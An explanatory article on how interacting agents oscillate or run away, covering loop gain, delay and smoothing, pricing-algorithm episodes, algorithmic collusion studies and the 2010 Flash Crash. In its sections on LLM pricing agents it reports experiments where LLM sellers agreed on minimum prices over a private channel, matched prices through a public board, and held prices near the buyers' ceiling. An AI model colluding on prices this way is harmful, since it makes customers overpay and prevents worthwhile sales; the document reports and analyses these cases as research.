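# Oscillation and runaway dynamics among learning agents that react to each other

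## What makes agents that react to each other oscillate or run away?

Oscillation and runaway are two ways a group of agents that react to one another can fail to settle. An agent here is anything that acts repeatedly by some rule, such as a program that sets prices, an algorithm that trades shares, a computer that adjusts how fast it sends data, or an LLM agent, which is a large language model that acts repeatedly through tools, messages or decisions. When agents share an environment, a feedback loop can form in which one agent's action changes what the others do, and their response changes what that agent does next. Even if every agent follows a sensible rule, the group may oscillate, swinging back and forth, or run away, climbing until it reaches a limit.

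Control engineers and economists worked out most of the mathematics of oscillation and runaway decades ago. AI researchers took it up more recently, as part of a wider concern about how many AI systems will interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market). It also lists seven risk factors for these failures, including private information, network effects and security holes. Another of the seven, "destabilising dynamics", covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos, abrupt shifts in behaviour, and the trouble a system has when other agents change the conditions it trained for.

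Dynamics need separate treatment because game theory is mostly about finding equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Knowing that one exists is little help in predicting whether agents that keep adjusting to each other will reach it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They are discussing agents that a single organisation configures and controls, which should be the easy case. A simple multiplication example with two agents shows why they are right.

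### Two agents and one loop

Agent A holds a number x and agent B holds a number y. Both numbers measure the distance from a fixed point, which is a joint state that neither agent's rule changes. B responds to A's last number by setting y' = b·x, and A responds to B's last number by setting x' = a·y. Each full trip around the loop therefore multiplies A's number by a·b.

That product is the gain of the loop, meaning how strongly the response around it reacts to a deviation. Keep b at 0.8, start A at 10, and vary only a:

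| a | a·b | A's number, trip by trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64 | shrinks from one side |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 10, −4, 1.6, −0.64 | swings and dies out |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | runs away |
| −1.5 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | swings ever more widely |

The size of a·b determines whether a deviation dies out, and its sign determines the shape of the path. Runaway is growth in one direction until something outside the loop stops it. At a gain of 1.2, a deviation of 10 grows to 383 after twenty trips around the loop. Two booksellers' pricing programs once ran away like this, with each setting its price as a multiple of the other's. Oscillation is repeated overshooting in alternate directions, and the swings can die out, persist or grow.

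The outcome depends on both agents. An A with a = 1.5 looks aggressive, but the pair settles if B has b = 0.5, because the loop's gain is 0.75. If B has b = 0.8 instead, the gain is 1.2 and the pair runs away. Auditing A alone therefore can't show which will happen.

### Many agents correcting the same gap

Suppose N agents respond to the same gap, such as a shortfall in a stock they share. Each closes a fraction g of it without allowing for the others. Together they remove N·g times the gap, so the next gap is (1 − N·g) times the last one. The gap shrinks as long as the total gain, N·g, lies between 0 and 2.

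If each agent corrects 30% of the gap at every step (g = 0.3) and the gap starts at 100, a single agent reduces it to 70, then 49, then 34. Five agents overcorrect, so the gap goes to −50, then 25, then −12.5, and the swings fade. With seven agents, it goes to −110, 121 and −133, and the swings keep growing. Although each agent follows the same cautious rule in all three cases, the group starts to overshoot at four agents and diverge at seven.

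The individual corrections add up here because all the agents act at the same moment on the same reading. This is called synchronization, when agents act at the same time or in the same way and their effects combine. Hammond and colleagues point out that the problem could grow if a few leading models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look diverse from outside.

In the Cournot model, a well-studied example from economics, firms that sell the same product each choose how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. If rivals make one more unit, a firm's most profitable response is to make half a unit less. *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition* (Villena and Araneda, 2015) describes what happens when all firms respond at once to the previous round's outputs. With two firms, outputs settle at the equilibrium. With three, they oscillate forever at constant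 amplitude, and with four or more, the equilibrium is unstable. As before, the reactions add up. If all N firms are off equilibrium by the same amount, each responds to the combined deviation of the N − 1 others at half strength, which multiplies the deviation by −(N − 1)/2 each round. That multiplier is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four.

Suppose four firms have no production costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 20 units. If they all start at 22 and each repeatedly makes its best reply to the others' last output, each firm's output goes to 17, 24.5, 13.25, 30.1, 4.8 and then 42.8. The next reply would be negative, so they all make 0. Each then responds to the others' zero output by making 50, and they alternate between 0 and 50 indefinitely.

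Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* that, with a straight-line price function and no negative output, firms that all make their best replies at the same time always end up either in a Nash equilibrium or in a cycle that repeats every two rounds. This holds for any number of firms, however their costs differ. They also note that firms which update at different times do reach the equilibrium, so whether the same firms are stable can depend only on whether they move together. This is the argument for jitter, which is random variation added to the timing of actions so that agents do not act together.

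The environment can also stabilize the loop. In an extension by the economist Fisher, which Villena and Araneda also describe, each firm's costs include a term d·q² in its own output q. A positive d makes each extra unit cost more than the last, which weakens every firm's reaction to the others. The N firms then settle whenever d exceeds (N − 3)/2, or 0.5 for four firms.

### What delay does to the limit

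So far every agent has reacted to the current gap. Delay is the number of rounds between a state of affairs and the reaction to it. Write β for the total gain and δ for the delay, and the shared gap follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − β·x(t−δ).

The agents are now correcting a gap that may no longer exist. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives the exact limit for β. The gap dies out if β is positive and below 2·sin(π/(4δ+2)), and oscillates with growing amplitude above that. The paper studies fact-checking that reaches a group of LLM agents late, but the equation holds for anything that corrects a gap this way. The paper's tests on real models gave much less clear-cut results than the algebra.

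The formula comes from finding when a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose the swing turns through an angle θ each round, with a full circle being one complete swing. Relative to the size of the swing, the change from one round to the next is 2·sin(θ/2) and the correction is β, so the two must be equal. The delayed correction must also line up in time with the change it produces. With a delay of δ rounds, the slowest swing that meets this condition has θ = π/(2δ+1), and substituting this into 2·sin(θ/2) gives the limit on β.

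Overshoot begins at a much lower gain than instability. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) quotes the exact condition: with a delay of k rounds, the gap can close without overshooting only if the gain is at most k^k/(k+1)^(k+1). The table compares the two limits.

| Delay (rounds) | Overshoot above a total gain of | Growing swings above a total gain of | Most agents with g = 0.3 that still settle | Rounds per full swing at the limit |
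|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | none | 22 |

One round of delay halves the limit on total gain. With that delay, three agents with g = 0.3 have a total gain of 0.9 and are stable, but adding a fourth raises the total to 1.2 and makes the group unstable. With five rounds of delay, even one such agent diverges when it reacts only to its own delayed information. For long delays the limit is close to π/(2δ+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest total gain at which a group stays stable.

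The last column helps in judging how long to watch for an oscillation. Without delay, an unstable gap flips sign every round, so the oscillation is easy to see. With five rounds of delay, a full swing takes about 22 rounds, and anyone who watches for only ten rounds will probably see what looks like a trend.

Stability also depends on which agent is late. In one of Itkin's examples, two corrections act on the same gap, a weak one with gain 0.1 and a strong one with gain 0.784. If both arrive one round late, the loop is stable. If the weak correction is immediate and the strong one arrives two rounds late, the loop diverges, even though the total delay is the same.

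### Why smoothing cures oscillation and not runaway

Damping is any change to the agents, timing, information or environment that makes deviations shrink. The most obvious kind is smoothing, in which an agent moves only a fraction α of the way to where its rule would send it.

Suppose that without smoothing, each round multiplies a deviation x by λ. With smoothing, the agent moves only a fraction α of the way from x to λ·x, the value its rule gives. Its new deviation is x + α(λ·x − x) = [1 − α(1 − λ)]·x, so smoothing changes the multiplier from λ to 1 − α(1 − λ).

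Smoothing can stop a growing oscillation, but it only slows a runaway. For an oscillation with λ = −1.2, going half the way each round changes the multiplier to −0.1, so the swing is nearly gone after one round. For a runaway with λ = 1.2, going half the way gives 1.1, and going a tenth of the way gives 1.02. The new multiplier, 1 + α(λ − 1), approaches 1 as α shrinks but stays above it because λ − 1 is positive. The deviation therefore keeps growing, though it takes about 35 rounds to double at 1.02, compared with about four at 1.2.

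With several agents, or with delay, a system has several multipliers, one for each pattern of deviation, and some may be complex numbers. A complex multiplier rotates the state as well as stretching it, so the state moves in a spiral. In general, if every multiplier λ has a real part below 1, a small enough α makes the system converge from nearby starting points. If any multiplier has a real part above 1, no α makes it converge.

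*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026) proves the positive half of this, which it describes as a classical result, for a neural network that feeds its output back into itself until the output stops changing. The network often circled its answer without reaching it. Since nobody knows λ in advance, the procedure finds α by trial, cutting it by a constant factor whenever the remaining error has stopped improving for a set number of rounds.

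Smoothing also stabilizes the Cournot firms. When ten firms reply at once, λ = −4.5, which is highly unstable, yet they settle if each moves less than 4/11 of the way to its best reply. However, an α small enough to stabilize a very large group makes every agent slow to follow a real change in conditions.

A runaway needs a different remedy, one that lowers the gain below 1. For example, an agent could give a weight of 0.8 to its usual reply and 0.2 to a fixed outside value, which reduces a gain of 1.2 to 0.96. Smoothing also takes an average, but with the agent's own last position, which is itself moving away in a runaway. If nobody can lower the gain, the remaining option is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit.

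Movahedi and colleagues show that smoothing also leaves every fixed point unchanged. Smoothing makes each agent take only a fraction of its usual step, and at a fixed point that step is zero. If the fixed point is a bad one, smoothing can at best help the group reach it.

### Where the paths end

In a linear model, a disturbance can only shrink, persist or grow forever. Real systems have floors, budgets and capacity limits, which can turn growth into a cycle or chaos. A cycle is a repeating sequence of joint states that does not settle, as when the Cournot firms alternated between 0 and 50. Chaotic movement never repeats, and two nearly identical starts soon lead to unrelated paths. Long-range prediction therefore fails even though no chance is involved. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which chaos becomes the norm in simple learning models as the number of agents grows, but they knew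 of no case in the frontier AI systems of early 2025.

An attractor is a state or pattern of behaviour that a system tends towards from many starting points, and a system may have several. Lock-in occurs when chance events early on determine which attractor the system reaches, and small deviations from it die out. The agents' reactions to each other will not then move the system to another attractor, even if every agent would do better there.

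Lock-in shows that an outcome can be stable without being good. Suppose the four Cournot firms have settled at 20 units each, so the price is 20 and each earns 400. If they all cut output to 12.5 units, the price would rise to 50 and each would earn 625, at the buyers' expense. The equilibrium is therefore worse for the firms than cutting output but better for their customers, and the multipliers have no bearing on whether it counts as a bad outcome. A stable outcome that is bad for someone is also easy to overlook, because the data stay constant.

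### When the agents learn

So far, a, b and g have been constants, but an agent that learns changes them as it goes. Hammond and colleagues distinguish non-adaptive agents, for which only the actions and the state of the environment vary, from adaptive agents, whose strategies also vary, driven by a learning algorithm with its own settings. Learning can therefore raise a loop's gain from 0.9 to 1.1. Each learner also faces non-stationarity, meaning that its environment keeps changing because the other learners in it are changing. As they change, what it learned about them earlier goes out of date.

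The learning algorithm also has a gain. In the economics of adaptive learning, this is the fraction of the error by which a learner corrects its estimate after each observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) describes the usual choices. A gain of 1/t gives each new observation less influence than the one before. A constant gain copes better with a changing environment, but learning is noisier and the stability conditions are different. In the previous section's terms, a gain of 1/t is smoothing with an α that shrinks over time. This α eventually becomes small enough to damp any oscillation whose λ has a real part below 1, but it cannot stop a runaway, however small it gets.

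Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank AI controllers by how much of themselves they may change while running. The lowest level has a fixed policy. At the next level, internal parameters and memory both evolve, and at higher levels the system switches strategies, rearranges its own workflow and finally revises its goals. Their main warning is that adapting and switching can each be stable alone but unstable together, and that delay makes the conditions for stability even stricter.

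An LLM agent's behaviour can change through its parameters or its memory. Training changes the parameters, or weights, and the change lasts. In-context adaptation changes the agent's behaviour in response to what it has read so far, without changing its weights. This can happen at every round, and the change lasts only as long as the context does. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't fix the rule by which the agent responds, so the gain can still change.

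del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, offer a neat demonstration. They had six copies of a model forecast a price for 50 rounds, and computed the actual price each round from the average forecast. In one market a higher average forecast raised the price, with a slope of 20/21. In the other it lowered the price, with a slope of −20/21. The resting price was 60 in both, so only the sign of the feedback differed. With the negative slope, prices swung around 60 and closed in on it, within 10 to 15 rounds for GPT-4 and about 25 for GPT-3.5. With the positive slope, GPT-3.5 followed trends into long bubble-like drifts, while GPT-4 settled slightly above 60.

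They then varied how many of its own earlier answers, with the reasoning, each agent could reread, while always including the full price history. With the same weights throughout, GPT-4 settled in both markets when it could reread three or five answers, and in neither when it could reread only one. These are old models, queried in spring 2024, and the numbers will not carry over to current ones. The finding that a prompt's contents can decide whether a loop converges seems much more likely to hold.

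A change of strategy mid-run is harder to plan for. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports on LLM agents trading an asset of known fundamental value. Markets with only copies of one frontier model stayed close to that value. Markets with five copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and one other agent produced a bubble in every run. In the worst markets, the price reached 14.9 times the fundamental value with no outside shock. Some of the more advanced agents first traded on fundamentals, then recognised that this no longer fitted the market and switched strategy. Some markets were calm for a while before the price shot up, so a test that ended during the calm would have missed the bubble.

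## How do pricing algorithms push each other's prices up, down or in cycles?

Feedback loops can form easily among online shops because sellers can see each other's prices and software can react to them in minutes. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites estimates that algorithms helped price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, and that by 2018 the average product price there changed every ten minutes. Most repricing tools follow simple rules. Dana Popescu of the business school INSEAD explains in *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* (INSEAD Knowledge) that a typical rule sets a price a percentage or fixed amount above or below a close competitor's.

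### The $23.7 million book

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out why, and described the episode in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has archived.

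Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268, a 27% increase that doubled them about every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at that rate would bring it to $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Prices growing at the same rate from $134.97 would take about 51 days to reach the peak, so the two programs may have run unattended for weeks.

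Each rule made sense on its own. profnath apparently wanted to have the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it had to charge well above profnath's price. Together, the rules pushed both prices up each round because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1.

Smoothing slows a runaway but doesn't stop it. If bordeebook had averaged each new price with its previous one, the price would have grown by a factor of 1.134 a day instead of 1.268, and would still have doubled every five and a half days.

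A price ceiling in one program would have been enough to limit both prices. If profnath's program had capped its price at $50, bordeebook's would have stopped at $63.53. But the ceiling would not have changed the gain below it, so the prices would still have climbed to those levels and stayed there.

Basing part of a price on cost lowers the gain. Suppose bordeebook gives half the weight to its usual rule and half to a fixed $40, based on what the book normally costs. The gain falls to 0.634, and the prices settle at $54.68 for bordeebook and $54.58 for profnath. Any weight above 21% on the fixed amount stops the growth, but a weight just above that still leaves the final price very high (about $205 at a weight of 25%). Popescu recommends a similar rule for sellers with better ratings than their rivals, in which the price is a base amount plus a percentage of the competitor's price. In her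 model, simple rules of this kind help a market reach equilibrium if sellers estimate the parameters well.

### Down to a penny

A fall in prices costs sellers more than a rise does, because people buy at the low prices, while nobody had to pay $23.7 million for the fly book. On 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, some goods on Amazon's UK site dropped to as little as 1p, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive. One seller complained that stock worth $15,000 had gone within 40 minutes, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014).

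Accounts of the cause differ. Fortune described a self-reinforcing loop, and Popescu blames a rule that priced each item slightly below competitors' prices. But The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* says that a problem at RepricerExpress sent incorrect prices to Amazon. The tool was also meant never to go below each seller's minimum price, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* says this safeguard somehow failed.

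Undercutting could produce such a fall. If two sellers each set their price 1% below the other's, every round of repricing multiplies the price by about 0.98, and a £50 item reaches a penny after about 424 rounds. For this to happen within an hour, the programs would need to complete a round every eight or nine seconds. A batch of faulty prices explains the episode at least as well, so the episode is weak evidence for a spiral between sellers. A working price floor would have prevented the damage in either case.

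In the linear model, the undercutting loop is stable because its gain of 0.98 is below 1, and prices converge to a fixed point of zero.

### Undercutting with a way back up

Prices stop falling when the programs reach a floor, and they stay there unless one program raises its price sharply. That starts the undercutting again, and the repeating pattern is called an Edgeworth cycle, after the economist Francis Edgeworth.

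Suppose sellers A and B use programs to price the same product, which costs each of them $10, and buyers always take the cheaper offer. The programs take turns setting prices. Each one charges $1 less than its rival, unless that price would be below $12, in which case it charges $20.

1. A charges $20, B replies with $19, A with $18, and so on down to A's $12.
2. B would now have to charge $11, which is below its floor, so it jumps to $20.
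3. A can raise its price from $12 to $19 and still be the cheaper seller, so it does.
4. B replies with $18, and the descent begins again.

Over a full cycle, the lowest price on offer averages $15.11. Between the floor and the ceiling, the loop's gain is exactly 1, because when one seller charges $1 more, the other's next price is also $1 higher. Deviations therefore don't grow, and no price overshoots a resting point. Prices fall slowly because of the $1 cuts and rise suddenly because of the jump.

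Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that such cycles don't require crude rules. In their model, two firms take turns setting prices, care about future profits and respond only to the rival's current price. An Edgeworth cycle can then be an equilibrium. Near the bottom, each firm would like the other to raise its price first, because whoever goes first loses its customers until the other follows. So at each turn, a firm raises its price with some probability and otherwise waits. The model also has equilibria in which the price stays constant at a high level.

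Timo Klein tested learning algorithms in this setting in 2021. Both sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation and gradually favours the price with the highest estimate. When Klein allowed only a few possible prices, the algorithms often settled on a constant price above the competitive level. As he allowed more, they more often ended up in price cycles, with average prices still above the competitive level.

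Sellers on Amazon have also found a way to start a price cycle deliberately. Popescu describes a seller who knows that a competitor's program updates at six each morning. The seller keeps its price high overnight, the program raises the competitor's price in response, and the seller then undercuts that price while still making a profit.

Leon Musolff measured the effect of such tactics in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, using data on third-party sellers. Sellers that started using repricing tools lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. Competitors did follow, and when a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Musolff's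 model suggests that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, but he found that cycling was still fairly rare.

Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Theories of collusion usually involve firms that monitor each other and punish anyone who cuts prices, and *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) points out that neither is prominent in an Edgeworth cycle. Researchers have documented similar price cycles both with and without proof of illegal price-fixing. A regulator therefore can't judge from a sawtooth price pattern whether competition is working. The average gap between price and cost is more informative.

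### Prices that settle too high

The most discussed pricing experiments ended with no visible instability. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices at the same time in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to charge more than the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round). When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices then gradually returned to the high level.

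The high price is therefore stable, although customers overpay in every round. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* defines as learning algorithms keeping prices above the competitive level without being designed to. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) explains that, besides transferring money from buyers to sellers, collusion can prevent worthwhile sales, because colluding firms supply less than competing ones would.

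The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) summarizes results from Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations when both adopted pricing software. Margins didn't change at stations with no local competitor. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, those stations should have gained too, which suggests that margins rose because of the way the two programs reacted to each other. However, the researchers couldn't observe adoption directly and inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices.

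Pricing algorithms may not need to learn to collude. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models sellers who each choose a fixed rule that sets their price based on the competitor's, and who can revise it only occasionally. Between revisions, each seller is committed to its rule, which a rival can quickly discover. The paper concludes that "collusion is inevitable and extreme collusion is commonplace".

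### Do these results survive outside the simulator?

Critics have found that the Q-learning results are fragile and change with how much the programs explore, their settings, the design of the market and whether all sellers use the same algorithm. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reviews this literature and cites a finding that learning programs can lower revenue when their competitors follow fixed rules.

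High prices can also appear without any collusive strategy. The two sellers in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) estimate demand with ordinary statistics and maximize only their immediate profit, so neither can reward or punish the other. Their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but before then both prices repeatedly drift up to collusive levels, stay there for a while and fall again. Someone who saw only one of these high-price periods could easily mistake it for collusion.

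*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about LLMs but includes a large benchmark. In its main market, each unit costs a seller 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and all 1,000 units of demand go to the seller with the lowest price, with ties split equally. Prices move in steps of 0.013. With two sellers, the Nash equilibrium prices are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. At 0.126, each seller earns 0.026 × 500 = 13, and undercutting by one step would earn the same amount, 0.013 × 1,000 = 13. At the next price up, a seller would earn more by undercutting.

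The researchers paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 combinations and ran each pairing for ten million rounds. In 25 of the pairings, prices ended in the competitive range. The clearest exception was an algorithm called UCB, whose prices stayed near the ceiling when it played a copy of itself. This is probably because UCB's choices involve almost no chance, so two copies tend to try the same prices in the same rounds, split the market each time and never learn how profitable undercutting is.

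This is good evidence against the idea that learning algorithms collude by default. It is weaker evidence about the prices buyers would pay in practice, because convergence can be extremely slow. Algorithms that couldn't use the rival's price typically needed about 640,000 rounds to converge, which is about twelve years at one price change every ten minutes.

### Pricing agents built on LLMs

How an LLM agent reacts to its rivals depends partly on its input. Bichler and colleagues tested this in pricing by deploying the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two ways.

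One version, the raw-history agent, sets a price every round after reading the history of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. Its prompt makes long-run profit the top priority. The other version, the summary agent, sees only how well each of its own past prices did. Every 25 rounds it assigns probabilities to prices, and a program uses them to draw a price each round until the next decision. Its prompt is more neutral.

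Two raw-history agents kept the market price at 0.322 on average, close to the ceiling of 0.36. Two summary agents quickly brought it down to 0.113. Buyers kept 15% of the available gains from trade with the raw-history agents and 95% with the summary agents.

To find which difference mattered, the researchers changed the raw-history agent one piece at a time. They ran these tests in a second market, where products differ and a seller that charges more keeps some of its customers. In the table, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Each row averages five runs.

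| Change to the raw-history agent | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Chooses from 21 fixed prices | 1.09 |
| Issues probabilities over those prices | 1.07 |
| Doesn't see the rival's price | 0.56 |
| Reads a summary instead of the full record | 0.53 |
| Reads a summary and doesn't see the rival's price | 0.31 |
| Both of these, with probabilities issued every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

The information an agent sees matters far more than the form of its answer. The evidence for the summary is firmer than the evidence for hiding the rival's price, where individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. A shorter memory didn't help. Agents that saw only the last five rounds in full, and chose from the fixed prices, reached 1.13. No setting brought prices down to the competitive level.

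The agents' written notes fit this pattern. In the main market, 94% of the raw-history agents' notes discussed the rival, mentioning things such as price wars or resetting prices after a low phase, compared with 34% of the summary agents' notes. Such notes may not reflect what drives a model's choices, but here they match its prices. When prices were high, the raw-history agents often turned down a profitable undercut on the grounds that the rival might respond with lower prices later.

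The raw-history agent also played against simple rules, in single runs that show what can happen but not how often. One rule always charged one step less than the agent's last price. Every five rounds, the agent raised its price to the ceiling and then stepped down ahead of the rule. This created an Edgeworth cycle in which the agent took 84% of the profit. In the second market, where an undercut seller loses only some of its customers, sellers had less reason to cycle. In two runs against a similar rule, both sellers stayed close to the joint-profit price.

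Another rule raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent matched the rule's price. Because a tie counts as a sale, the rule kept raising its price and the agent kept following, until both reached the most buyers would pay in round 21 and stayed there. The fly book's price climbed in much the same way, but without that limit to stop it.

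A faster learner was harder to exploit. The coin betting algorithm, which uses the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned, priced just below the agent and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell.

When the researchers mixed LLM agents deployed in different ways, they again saw both lock-in and cycles. They paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that made a decision every round. When the summary agent could see its rival's price, both settled near the ceiling, and the summary agent took 66% of the profit by occasionally undercutting by one step. When it couldn't, prices cycled around a lower average of 0.26. Three raw-history agents also cycled, while four locked in at the ceiling from round 74, so adding a fourth competitor didn't lower prices. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra,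 two raw-history agents again alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it. These were also single runs, so they don't establish how any mix of agents usually behaves.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) found more competitive pricing in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, where two LLM suppliers set prices for ten rounds without access to each other's decisions. Their prices fluctuated at first and then approached the Nash equilibrium. The experiment was short, but its result is consistent with the lower prices that Bichler and colleagues found when agents couldn't see their rivals' prices.

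Direct communication makes coordination even easier. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost them 10 each wholesale, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

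Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because identical sellers in perfect competition would also charge the same price. To judge whether the agents colluded, we need to know how far their price was above the wholesale cost.

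Ordinary online shops also display their prices publicly. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or aggregated information instead of rivals' individual prices. Their mixed market shows a limit to this remedy. The summary agent couldn't see its rival's price, but it still followed that price upwards because its own sales held up when it charged more.

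## How did automated trading crash a market in minutes, and do trading halts help?

The fly book's price took weeks to run away, but financial markets can move much faster. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of them in the next fifteen minutes. No news that afternoon explains the fall or the recovery.

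### How the selling fed itself

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. The standard account comes from a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the crash in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before.

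At 2:32 pm New York time, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. This rule is sensible on most days because a busy market can usually absorb more sales than a quiet one.

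Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in this group. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, yet they traded well over a million that day. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. They were largely passing the same contracts around, which raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post about the report, attributes the crash to this loop.

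Suppose B contracts would change hands each minute without the program, and each contract it sells leads to m trades in total, counting its own sale and every resale. If the program sells S(t) contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

S(t+1) = 0.09·(B + m·S(t)).

The gain of this loop is 0.09·m. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45, and the program's sales level off at about 1.8 times the pace they would have had without counting the volume the program created. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, the gain exceeds 1, and sales grow every minute until the order is complete or something stops the trading.

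Nobody has published the real value of m, and prices could crash even if the gain in this loop were below 1. As prices fell, buyers withdrew, so each further sale moved the price more. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and there were buy orders left for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

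The fall had already spread to the stock market, because some traders bought cheap E-minis while selling the shares in the index. Many shares then ran out of buyers too. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three calm days before, tending to sell just before prices fell. They accounted for 34% of the volume sold to existing bids overall, but 55% in the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. The study doesn't establish that this selling caused the drops, but it shows why testing those 16 accounts on an ordinary day would have done little to predict how the market would respond to a huge sell order.

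### Who caused the crash, and what ended it?

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader plans to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his program put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price for over two hours before the sharp fall.

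Sarao later pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so they almost never traded. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which is a weaker claim than causing the crash. He also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

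In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later prices. They consider it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash, and think the large sale in an already unsettled market is enough to explain it. They can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders, because outsiders don't have access to those programs.

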